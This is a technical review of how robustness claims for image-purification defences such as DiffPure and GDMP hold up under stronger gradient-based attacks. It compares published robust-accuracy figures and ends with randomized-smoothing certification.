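Earlier evaluations usually averaged too few EOT runs, between 10 and 20. Kassis and colleagues repeatedly estimated the gradient for one image and found that the estimates kept getting closer together as the number of runs rose to about 64. With fewer runs, noise wastes part of each PGD step. More PGD steps can partly compensate, which may be why Li and colleagues gained nothing from going beyond 20 runs in a 200-step attack.

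Kassis and colleagues also found a faulty surrogate in the code for DiffHammer, the attack by Wang and colleagues. The code saved images from a purifier with small steps but computed derivatives as if the steps had been larger, so the resulting gradient was wrong for both step sizes.

These faults can produce plausible gradients with no error message, so the evaluator has to look for them. Kassis and colleagues compared every recomputed image with the saved one and required an exact match. Du and colleagues checked that their checkpointed gradients agreed with ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

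### DiffPure's robust accuracy from 2022 to 2026

The table shows the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are ordinary image classifiers with 28 and 70 layers.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Classifier | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 EOT runs | WRN-28-10 | Single run | 70.64% |
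| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 20 EOT runs | WRN-28-10 | Single run | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 128 EOT runs | WRN-28-10 | Single run | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 20 EOT runs | WRN-28-10 | Single run | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 20 EOT runs | WRN-28-10 | Scores averaged over 50 runs | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 EOT runs | WRN-70-16 | Majority vote of 10 | 39.45% |
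| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 EOT runs | WRN-70-16 | Worst-of-10 | 17.19% |

The rows are not directly comparable because they differ in classifier, attack length and scoring rule, and the evaluators drew their own samples of 256 to 512 images. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the smallest sample and 4 for the largest.

The fall in robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.84% came mostly from abandoning the adjoint method. Lee and Kim also replaced AutoAttack with PGD, but PGD with adjoint gradients had left accuracy at 74.38%. The later single-run figures, 48.05% and 43.53%, are close to the surrogate result of 46.84%, one above and one below, and sampling error could explain the differences. The final drop to 17.19% reflects the scoring rule, since the same attack method left accuracy at 39.45% under a majority vote.

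Even the majority-vote figure depends on the number of runs. Kassis and colleagues measured 47.72% robust accuracy with 128 runs for both the vote and the gradient. This is higher than the figure for a vote of 10, although a better gradient should have lowered it. One likely reason is that their attack stops at its first success, and random variation is more likely to flip a vote of 10 than a vote of 128.

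DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore probably between 40% and 50%, whether each image is classified from one run or by a vote over several. The later results reverse the ranking found by Nie and colleagues, who reported 70.64% for DiffPure and 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data.

Robust accuracy also fell on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 classifier at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93%, while Du and colleagues measured 22% with exact gradients and 50 runs. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so their margin of error is about 8 points, but the drop of about 19 points is more than twice that.

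### Guided purifiers

GDMP adds guidance to a diffusion purifier and cleans each CIFAR-10 image four times in a row, with 36 denoising steps each time. Its designers reported 90.06% robust accuracy under an attack that ignored the purifier. Lee and Kim measured 75.59% with BPDA and 24.06% with a surrogate. Kassis and colleagues used exact gradients that included the guidance and measured 19.53% for single runs. On the larger classifier, they measured 16.80% under a majority vote of 10 and 7.03% under worst-of-10.

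Lee and Kim also tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on mean squared error or SSIM, two measures of similarity to the input. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness, presumably because pulling the image towards an attacked input restores some of the perturbation. Attacks using BPDA revealed almost none of this loss of robustness. An evaluator who relied on BPDA would have chosen the SSIM version, which was the most accurate on clean images and by far the easiest to attack.

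MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that leaves out the guidance gradient has no useful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10 was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradient and used 128 runs, they measured 2.73% under worst-of-128 scoring and 25.78% under a majority vote. The majority vote is the fairer comparison with the original figure, because worst-of-128 scoring allows 128 chances of an error at each attack step. The majority-vote result is still 67 points below the reported one and leaves MimicDiffusion weaker than DiffPure.

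### The energy-based purifier

The energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues had 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA, and no one had attacked it with exact gradients because each image takes 1,500 steps. Each step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)})+\eta z_k,$$

where U is the energy network, η sets the step size and zₖ is random noise. The step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives of U:

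$$\frac{\partial x^{(k+1)}}{\partial x^{(k)}}=I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x^{(k)}).$$

The original network uses leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight lines joined at zero. Their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the join, so the step's Jacobian is the identity matrix. Du and colleagues point out that exact backpropagation and BPDA with the identity then give the same attack. As with a rounding function, the gradient is correct but contains no information about how the purifier responds to larger changes.

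They therefore trained a new energy network with smooth activations, which have useful second derivatives. With 50 runs per image, its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under PGD with exact gradients. Its clean accuracy was 84.51%, close to the original purifier's.

The often-quoted fall from 54.90% to 6.08% therefore compares two different networks, and the like-for-like result is the fall from 49.80% to 6.08%. The original network may be just as weak as the smooth one, since they have the same structure and similar accuracy, but the smooth network could also be easier to attack for other reasons. An attack could test this by running the original network on the forward pass and substituting the smooth one on the backward pass.

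### How far BPDA falls short

BPDA was the usual attack on purifiers before checkpointing became common. The next table compares it with attacks that use more accurate gradients on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP is an earlier purifier with at most eight steps, so Lee and Kim could attack it with ordinary backpropagation.

| Purifier | Scoring | BPDA | Better gradient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Single run | 66.91% | 33.48% (exact) | Lee and Kim |
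| DiffPure | Scores averaged over 50 runs | 86.08% | 41.76% (exact) | Du and colleagues |
| Diffusion purifier of Blau and colleagues | Scores averaged over 50 runs | 76.47% | 35.48% (exact) | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure | Majority vote of 10 | 72.27% | 39.45% (exact) | Kassis and colleagues |
| GDMP | Majority vote of 10 | 53.52% | 16.80% (exact) | Kassis and colleagues |

BPDA overestimated robust accuracy by 33 to 44 points in these tests. It treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. Although the purifier's output stays close to its input, ignoring the small differences between them evidently weakens the attack.

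A stricter scoring rule can make a weaker attack look stronger. BPDA left DiffPure with 32.81% robust accuracy under worst-of-10 scoring, while exact gradients left it with 39.45% under a majority vote.

### AutoAttack or PGD with EOT

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under PGD and 63.60% under AutoAttack. For ADP, the figures were 33.48% and 59.53%. PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, which may account for part of the gap. Randomness could also affect AutoAttack more, because its version of PGD adjusts the step size by comparing losses, and random variation in the loss can make a weak adversarial image seem strong.

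Du and colleagues found almost no difference between PGD and the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's PGD. They ran both attacks with exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 EOT runs, then rescored the saved images with 50 new runs. DiffPure's accuracy was 41.76% under PGD and 42.75% under the AutoAttack version. The evaluation that found a larger gap used different gradients, attack lengths and scoring, so comparing the two doesn't show which of these explains the change.

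The choice of attack also depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) accepts that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but uses it with full gradients so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. Reporting PGD results as well would keep that comparison and guard against overestimating robustness.

### Attacks designed for diffusion purifiers

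DiffAttack adds a loss at each denoising step that pushes the intermediate images away from their normal course. DiffHammer favours purification runs that share a weakness. It saves computation by combining approximate gradients from many runs and backpropagating fully through only one representative run, which Wang and colleagues call gradient grafting. They report that DiffHammer gets most of its effect within 10 to 30 attack steps.

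Wang and colleagues evaluated DiffPure under worst-of-10 and measured robust accuracy of 36.91% against ordinary PGD, 33.79% against DiffAttack and 22.66% against DiffHammer. Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected gradients, using AutoAttack as the ordinary attack, and measured 17.19%, 15.63% and 10.16%, respectively. DiffHammer's lead over the ordinary attack shrank from 14 points to 7. Correcting the gradient lowered robust accuracy against the ordinary attack by about 20 points, more than the 14-point drop from switching to DiffHammer in the first evaluation.

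DiffAttack's benefit is even less certain. On DiffPure, it matched ordinary AutoAttack under a majority vote, and on GDMP it was 2.35 points stronger, or six images out of 256. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, a transformer classifier, it was weaker, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues argue that the extra losses interfere with a search that already works through the whole purifier.

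An ordinary attack with checked gradients is therefore the better starting point, although DiffHammer's cheaper gradients could make a longer search affordable.

### A low-frequency attack with a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that changes broad areas of the image smoothly, because a purifier's noise easily masks sharp changes to single pixels. The attack, adapted from a method for removing image watermarks, passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It learns separate weights for each pixel, along with a direct change to the image.

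The attack limits the change to an image by LPIPS distance, with a maximum of 0.05, instead of using an ε bound. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with WRN-28-10 and 3.13% with WRN-70-16, even when each prediction was a majority vote over 128 runs. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers tested.

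These figures are not directly comparable to DiffPure's results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the attack may change some pixels by much more than that. Adversarial training did not help either, as accuracy was 0.78% with an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 behind DiffPure.

Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit of 0.05 from earlier work and say it guarantees that changes are too subtle to notice. LPIPS only approximates human judgement, so that claim is too strong without a test on people. But the result shows that a purifier can keep some robustness to changes within a small ℓ∞ bound and have almost none to smoother changes outside it.

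## Finding out which part of the pipeline provides the robustness

An ordinary classifier behind a good purifier and an adversarially trained classifier behind a useless front end could both have an end-to-end robust accuracy of 45%, even though only the purifier is worth the computation it takes.

Robustness depends on both networks at once. Suppose the front end multiplies the size of every perturbation by c, and the classifier keeps the correct label as long as the cleaned image changes by less than r. The pipeline then withstands every attack within the budget if

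$$c\,\varepsilon<r.$$

Halving c increases robustness exactly as much as doubling r. To find out which network provides the robustness, an evaluator has to change one network while keeping the other fixed, or measure c and r separately.

### Comparing the pipeline with its parts

The evaluator needs two classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, preferably with the same architecture. Each classifier needs three measurements on the same images at the same budget:

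- The classifier alone, under a strong attack such as AutoAttack.
- The pipeline, under an attack computed on the classifier alone.
- The pipeline, under the best available end-to-end attack.

The table gives the likely explanation for each pattern.

| Classifier | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High accuracy under the classifier-only attack, near 0% end to end | The front end protects only against people who do not know about it, as with the guided denoiser |
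| Ordinary | Well above 0% end to end, after checks on the attack | The front end provides the robustness, since the classifier has none |
| Adversarially trained | The same end-to-end accuracy with and without the front end | The front end adds nothing |
| Adversarially trained | Lower accuracy with the front end | The front end does harm |
| Adversarially trained | Higher accuracy with the front end | The front end helps, or the end-to-end attack is too weak |
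| Either | The classifier-only attack beats the end-to-end attack | The gradient is masked, and the end-to-end figure is too high |

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy for both the classifier alone and the full pipeline, but the overestimate is usually larger for the pipeline because it is harder to attack. A measured benefit from the front end is therefore probably too large. A measured loss is more trustworthy, because a better attack on the pipeline could only increase it.

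Lee and Kim report most of these measurements, for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They varied t*, which sets how much noise the purifier adds. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training. The last row shows a larger, leading adversarially trained network. The results for the ordinary classifier come from a separate experiment with the same kind of purifier.

| Classifier | No purifier | Purifier, t* = 0.1 | Purifier, t* = 0.2 |
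|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0% | 44.77% | 50.43% |
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Leading adversarially trained network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier clearly provides the robustness of the pipeline with the ordinary classifier. It adds nothing to TRADES and lowers the strongest classifier's robust accuracy by 11 to 16 points. The loss is still at least 8 points if AutoAttack's lower figure of 66.10% replaces the 69.03%. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together, but they used the inexact adjoint gradient.

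The benefits do not add together because the purifier also changes the image in ways unrelated to the attack. An ordinary classifier gains more from a smaller perturbation than it loses from these changes. A robust classifier could already handle most of the perturbation, so it gains little to offset the loss. With more noise, all three pipelines end up between 50% and 53%, and the choice of classifier hardly matters.

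### Defences that added little or did harm

PixelDefend also failed to make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. To see how common this is, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-attacked nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative process on each test image. Seven alter the image. The other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, act on the classifier's internal features, so they are not front ends, but the same comparison applies. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

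| Defence | Reported | Re-attacked | Classifier alone | Running time compared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Jointly trained one-step purifier | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
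| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every reported figure was too high. Croce and colleagues conclude that four defences weakened a classifier that was already robust. For SODEF, HD and natural supervision, the drop is two points or less, so the safer conclusion is that they added nothing. HD also left two other robust classifiers almost unchanged. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is stronger evidence of weakening. ADP is the only defence that added much. It raised an undefended classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to about a third, which is still well below what adversarial training achieves.

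#### Anti-adversary

Anti-adversary shows how a defence can raise measured accuracy without affecting robustness. It changes the incoming image in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, these steps cannot change the predicted label, so an image that fools the classifier also fools the pipeline.

The extra confidence flattens the loss, which weakens PGD and attacks that rely on the model's scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it left accuracy at 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial images computed against the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

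#### AID-purifier

AID-purifier uses a second network, trained to recognise attacked images from the classifier's internal responses. It changes the input in about 10 small steps to lower that network's estimate of the probability that the image was attacked. Its designers tested it mostly with attacks on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues also used BPDA to attack the whole pipeline, and the two tests led to opposite conclusions on two of the three datasets.

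| Test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Pipeline, classifier-only attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| Pipeline, end-to-end attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the purifier appears to add 7 to 9 points under the classifier-only attack but removes about 5 under the end-to-end attack. On SVHN it does seem to help, but the classifier it started from was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can give more than 40% on that dataset without a purifier. The comparison should therefore include the best classifier available for the same effort, as well as the one the designers used.

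#### SODEF

When Lee and Kim attacked SODEF with exact gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, compared with 53.69% without SODEF. Croce and colleagues had already found that SODEF gave no benefit, using an attack that didn't need its gradient. They used APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, to compute adversarial images on the plain TRADES classifier, and SODEF classified 52.2% of them correctly.

Repeating the test with the full AutoAttack, which SODEF's designers had used, gave an accuracy of 60.9%. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it usually fails on a robust classifier, so most of the images tested were clean. An evaluator who overlooks this will conclude that almost any front end improves an adversarially trained classifier.

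### Measuring how much the front end shrinks a perturbation

The comparisons above treat each network as a box. An evaluator can also look between them and estimate c, the factor by which the front end changes the size of a perturbation. For a perturbation η, Liu and Wei define the compression rate as

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|g(x+\eta)-g(x)\|_2}{\|\eta\|_2}.$$

A value below 1 means the front end shrinks the perturbation. The reference point is the purified clean image g(x) rather than the original x, because a purifier also changes clean images.

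If the front end is random, both runs must use the same random draws. Liu and Wei purified many slightly different versions of a CIFAR-10 image, which lay at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.004 from their centre. After purification, this distance was 0.241 with the draws fixed and 3.282 with fresh draws each time. The purifier's own noise caused about 170 times as much variance as the differences between the inputs, so a comparison with fresh draws mostly measures that noise.

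#### Predicting robust accuracy

The compression rate and a measurement of the classifier can together predict the pipeline's robustness. If the purifier multiplies perturbations by 0.231, an attack budget of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.85/255 at the classifier. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of purified clean images that the classifier still labels correctly when attacked at that smaller budget. Liu and Wei measured the compression rate with random noise and used PGD only on the classifier, so the prediction needs no gradient through the purifier.

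They compared the predictions with the results of end-to-end PGD by an attacker who knows the random draws. DDPM draws noise both when corrupting the image and when cleaning it. DDIM draws noise only in the corrupting stage, and the reverse-only version skips that stage.

| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
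| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Liu and Wei saw a similar effect when they increased the amount of noise in DDPM. The compression rate fell from 0.552 to 0.201, and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. This is good evidence that a purifier's robustness to an attacker who knows the draws comes from shrinking perturbations. The relationship can also be used to check the attack. If the predicted robust accuracy is 26% and PGD with known draws leaves 70%, something is probably wrong with the PGD attack.

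#### Average and worst directions

Testing with random noise measures the purifier's average compression rate, but an attacker can choose the direction that the purifier shrinks least. Suppose a purifier passes 30 of an image's 3,072 directions unchanged and multiplies the rest by 0.2. Its average compression rate is about 0.22, yet a perturbation confined to those 30 directions passes through at full size.

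Diffusion purifiers behave somewhat like this. Liu and Wei found that the purifiers strongly shrink changes that make an image look unnatural, but mostly preserve changes that turn one natural image into another. This may be why two of the three predictions were too high. An evaluator should therefore also compute the compression rate for the perturbation that the attack found. If it is much higher than the average, the front end works poorly in that perturbation's direction.

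### Swapping the classifier after the attack

Another test is to compute adversarial images with one classifier behind the front end, then replace the classifier with a separately trained one and score the same images again. If the front end is random, the evaluator should use the same random draws both times, so that only the classifier changes.

If the second classifier labels most of the images correctly, the purified images still show the right object, and the attack depended on a weakness of the original classifier. If it makes the same errors, the front end may have produced an image that really does look like another class, or the two classifiers may share a weakness, since adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. To tell which, the evaluator can measure how well attacks transfer between the two classifiers without the front end, at a budget reduced by the compression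 rate. Showing the purified images to people would also help.

Lee and Kim did a related experiment in which they kept the classifier and changed the purifier's sampling method. At t* = 0.1, accuracy with DDPM purification was 44.77% on adversarial images computed with DDPM and 46.68% on those computed with DDIM. With DDIM purification, accuracy was 40.51% on the DDPM images and 37.15% on the DDIM images. The attack therefore hardly depends on the details of sampling. But both methods use a diffusion model and the same classifier, so the result doesn't show whether the weakness is in the diffusion model or the classifier.

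### Whether the attack targets the purifier

Kassis and colleagues argue that the weakness is in the purifier. They present a theorem that an attack with exact gradients targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier" and makes it generate adversarial images. If that were right, a better classifier would help little, and designers should concentrate on the purifier.

#### The argument

Let e(z) be the probability that the classifier mislabels a purified image z, and p(z | x) the probability density of the purifier's outputs for the input x. The attacker wants to maximise the average error:

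$$Q(x)=\int e(z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz.$$

Kassis and colleagues write this for the whole sequence of denoised images, but the reasoning is the same. They take the gradient with respect to x:

$$\nabla_x Q(x)=\int e(z)\,\nabla_x\,p(z\mid x)\,dz.$$

Here e(z) acts as a constant because it depends on z and not directly on x, so the gradient applies only to the purifier's distribution. From this they conclude that the attack works by changing what the purifier generates. They also write the diffusion model's weights as a function of x and describe the attack as optimising those weights.

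#### Testing the argument

The equations are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. With θ for the purifier's random draws, the same gradient can also be written as

$$\nabla_x Q(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[J_{g_\theta}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z e(z)\Big|_{z=g_\theta(x)}\Big].$$

This is the chain rule averaged over the draws, and it includes the classifier's gradient. Kassis and colleagues also use this form to show that EOT computes the gradient they need. The classifier's gradient is missing from the earlier equation only because of how they wrote the integral.

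Suppose the front end g only adds Gaussian noise to the image and has no network. The theorem's argument still applies, because e(z) is still a constant in the integral, and it would imply that the attack targets the noise. But the Jacobian of this front end is the identity, so the chain rule gives the classifier's own gradient averaged over the noise, and the attack could only be exploiting the classifier.

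Describing the weights as a function of x does not help either, because the attack never changes the diffusion model's weights. It changes the images the model receives, and therefore its outputs, as it would with any front end.

The theorem does support a weaker claim, that an attacker can influence what the purifier produces. This is true even if the diffusion model is perfect. Kassis and colleagues quote an earlier result that such a purifier generates a natural image z with probability proportional to

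$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|z-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where p(z) is the density of natural images and α is about 0.90 at DiffPure's usual setting. The input x appears in the formula, so moving it makes some natural images more likely and others less. Each pixel value can move by only about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, but over 3,072 values the total shift is about ten standard deviations in a single direction. A purifier that always produced natural images could still produce one of the wrong class.

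#### What the measurements suggest

The theorem doesn't show which network causes the failures, but the experiments give some indication. Liu and Wei predicted robust accuracy fairly well from the purifier's average compression rate and the classifier's own sensitivity. This suggests that the purifier usually shrinks the perturbation, but an ordinary classifier fails on the small perturbation that remains. If so, a more robust classifier should help. In Lee and Kim's results at t* = 0.1, the strongest classifier scored 58.24%, compared with 44.77% for the ordinary one.

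At t* = 0.2 the difference was only 2.5 points, which is within the sampling error. Most of the remaining errors there probably come from the purifier, either because the attack steers it towards another class or because so much noise erases the object. Which part provides the robustness therefore seems to depend on how much noise the purifier adds. The purifier may also cause the errors under the low-frequency attack that Kassis and colleagues developed, since an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept less than 1% accuracy. Swapping the classifier and measuring compression on those images would test this directly.

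### The purifier's training data

An evaluator can also keep the classifier and purification procedure fixed and change only the purifier's training data. Du and colleagues did this with Blau and colleagues' diffusion purifier, placed in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. One version was trained on pictures of food and another on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet. The table gives results at 8/255, with scores averaged over 50 runs.

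| Purifier's training data | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 43.33% | 37.89% |
| Food | 82.75% | 36.86% | 7.65% |

The purifier trained on food images lost only 8 points of clean accuracy but almost all of its robustness. Adding noise and removing it is therefore not enough, and the purifier must also have learned what the classifier's images normally look like. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has, because a purifier can leave an image recognisable without removing much of the perturbation.

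BPDA would have led to a different ranking. Under BPDA, the CIFAR-10 purifier scored 33 points higher than the CINIC-10 purifier, although the two were about equally robust under exact gradients. The food purifier scored 36.86%, only 6.5 points below the CINIC-10 purifier, while the gap under exact gradients was about 30 points.

Du and colleagues suggest that a purifier trained on varied data could protect classifiers it was not specifically trained for. The CINIC-10 result is weak evidence for this, because CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10 images. A fairer test would use a large and varied dataset with no images from the classifier's own dataset.

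### Training against an attack on the whole pipeline

Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on images attacked without it, and so did Collaert and colleagues with two versions of FlowPure. End-to-end attacks reduced all three to about 1% or less. An obvious remedy is to include the front end when generating the training attacks:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(g(x')),y).$$

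A designer who applies adversarial training to the pipeline can update the weights of the classifier, the front end or both, and the choice affects what the result shows. If the classifier learns from attacked images, it may become robust on its own, so the evaluator needs to compare the pipeline with the same classifier trained the same way without the front end.

#### Thermometer encoding

The training also depends on how well the designer solves the inner maximisation. Thermometer encoding's designers, for example, adversarially trained a classifier behind the encoding, using the attack they had developed for it. The model's accuracy was about 80% under that attack, but fell to 30% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA.

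The model had learned to resist a weak attack, and neither that attack nor attacks transferred from another network could reveal the problem. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists 77.7% accuracy for adversarially trained thermometer encoding under transferred PGD, compared with 64.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Under strong white-box attacks, ordinary adversarial training kept just under 50%, so the encoding seems to have made the classifier worse.

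#### ME-Net

ME-Net randomly deletes pixels from an image, then fills them in by finding a table of numbers with few independent rows that fits the remaining pixels. This preserves broad shapes, which such tables can represent well, and should destroy the fine structure of a perturbation. Yang and colleagues made 10 differently masked versions of each training image and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. At test time the pipeline uses one random mask.

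Yang and colleagues trained one version of ME-Net normally and another adversarially. The normally trained version labelled 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under transferred PGD, 87.4% under an attack that needs only predicted labels, and 93.0% under SPSA. They also reported that the adversarially trained version was more robust than earlier defences under BPDA, and considered it an advantage that ME-Net could be combined with adversarial training.

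Later tests do not support the high figures for the normally trained version. Lee and Kim list ME-Net at 15% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT and 94% accuracy on clean images. The clean accuracy suggests that this is the version without adversarial training. Its high scores under query attacks probably come from the random masks, which make it hard for an attacker to tell whether a small change has helped.

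Most of the adversarially trained version's robustness could therefore come from the adversarial training. To show that ME-Net contributes, an evaluator would have to adversarially train the same classifier without ME-Net and attack both versions, with enough averaging over the masks.

#### Training only the purifier

Leaving the classifier unchanged avoids this problem, since any improvement must then come from the purifier. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) started with generative models that fill in missing parts of an image. They generated training images with the fast gradient sign method, hid parts of each one, usually after adding noise, and trained the purifier to restore it so that a fixed classifier would label it correctly. They contrast this with an earlier method by Ryu and Choi, which trained both the purifier and the classifier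 and took longer.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AToP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.73% to 59.18% for an autoencoder purifier and from 59.57% to 72.85% for a generative adversarial network purifier. Lin and colleagues compared the 72.85% with DiffPure's original 70.64%, which attacks using exact gradients later reduced to between 40% and 50%. AutoAttack tends to be weak against randomized purifiers, so AToP's figure may also be too high.

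They also used PGD with 20 EOT runs and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The table gives the results after 20 steps for three ways of hiding parts of the image.

| Random change before purification | Clean accuracy without → with AToP | Robust accuracy without → with AToP |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 93.36% → 93.36% | 15.04% → 22.46% |
| Noise and masks | 84.18% → 90.04% | 63.09% → 68.75% |
| Noise and masks that together cover every pixel | 75.98% → 80.02% | 26.17% → 41.60% |

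AToP raised robust accuracy in all three cases. With noise and masks, the version that produced the best AutoAttack results, robust accuracy rose by 5.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.9, so the purifier may simply have become better at restoring images, whether attacked or not. In the other two cases, robust accuracy rose by more than clean accuracy changed, which is better evidence of added robustness.

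Even these figures are uncertain. Lin and colleagues used BPDA with the identity in this part of their study, although an attacker could differentiate their purifiers, which are ordinary networks. In every case, accuracy also fell by 1 to 5 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, so the attack had not converged. Training on a one-step attack can also cause a network to mask its gradients. With masks alone, the trained pipeline classified 91.99% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method but only 36.72% under 20-step PGD, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

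Diffusion purifiers are much harder to train this way. Lin and colleagues needed 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a diffusion model on them, compared with 62 seconds for the generative adversarial network. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a method that first generates adversarial images against the purifier and classifier together, then, in a separate stage, fine-tunes the purifier to reduce the classifier's loss on them.

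Generating the images in advance saves computation, but they are attacks on the purifier before fine-tuning. Once its weights change, a new attack may find errors that the stored images do not cover. Standard adversarial training avoids this by generating new attacks throughout training. An evaluator should therefore attack the finished pipeline from scratch with exact gradients, and compare the result with the same attack on the pipeline before the purifier was fine-tuned. Repeating both attacks with a different classifier would show whether the purifier has learned to remove perturbations or only to suit the classifier used in training.

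## Proving a lower bound for a denoiser and classifier

Attacks can only put an upper bound on a pipeline's robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing, which needs no gradients, gives a lower bound by proving, one image at a time, that no ℓ2 change below a certain size can alter the label.

### Voting over noisy copies

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs them all through the denoiser g and the classifier f, and takes the most common label. With unlimited copies, this gives a new classifier:

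$$h(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\xi}\big[f(g(x+\xi))=c\big],$$

where ξ is the noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with standard deviation σ, and c is a label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that h gives the same label to every image less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

away from x in ℓ2. Here p is a lower bound on the probability that one noisy copy gets the top label, and it must be above 0.5. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32.

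The proof considers the worst possible pipeline. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The most harmful arrangement puts all the errors behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, on the side the cloud is moving towards. The chance that a copy gets the original label then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when δ has length R. The proof makes no assumption about f or g, which may even be random, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. But a real pipeline's errors need not be arranged so badly, and the vote may withstand much larger changes than R.

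Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run about 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run a new, larger set, usually 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a value of p that the true probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
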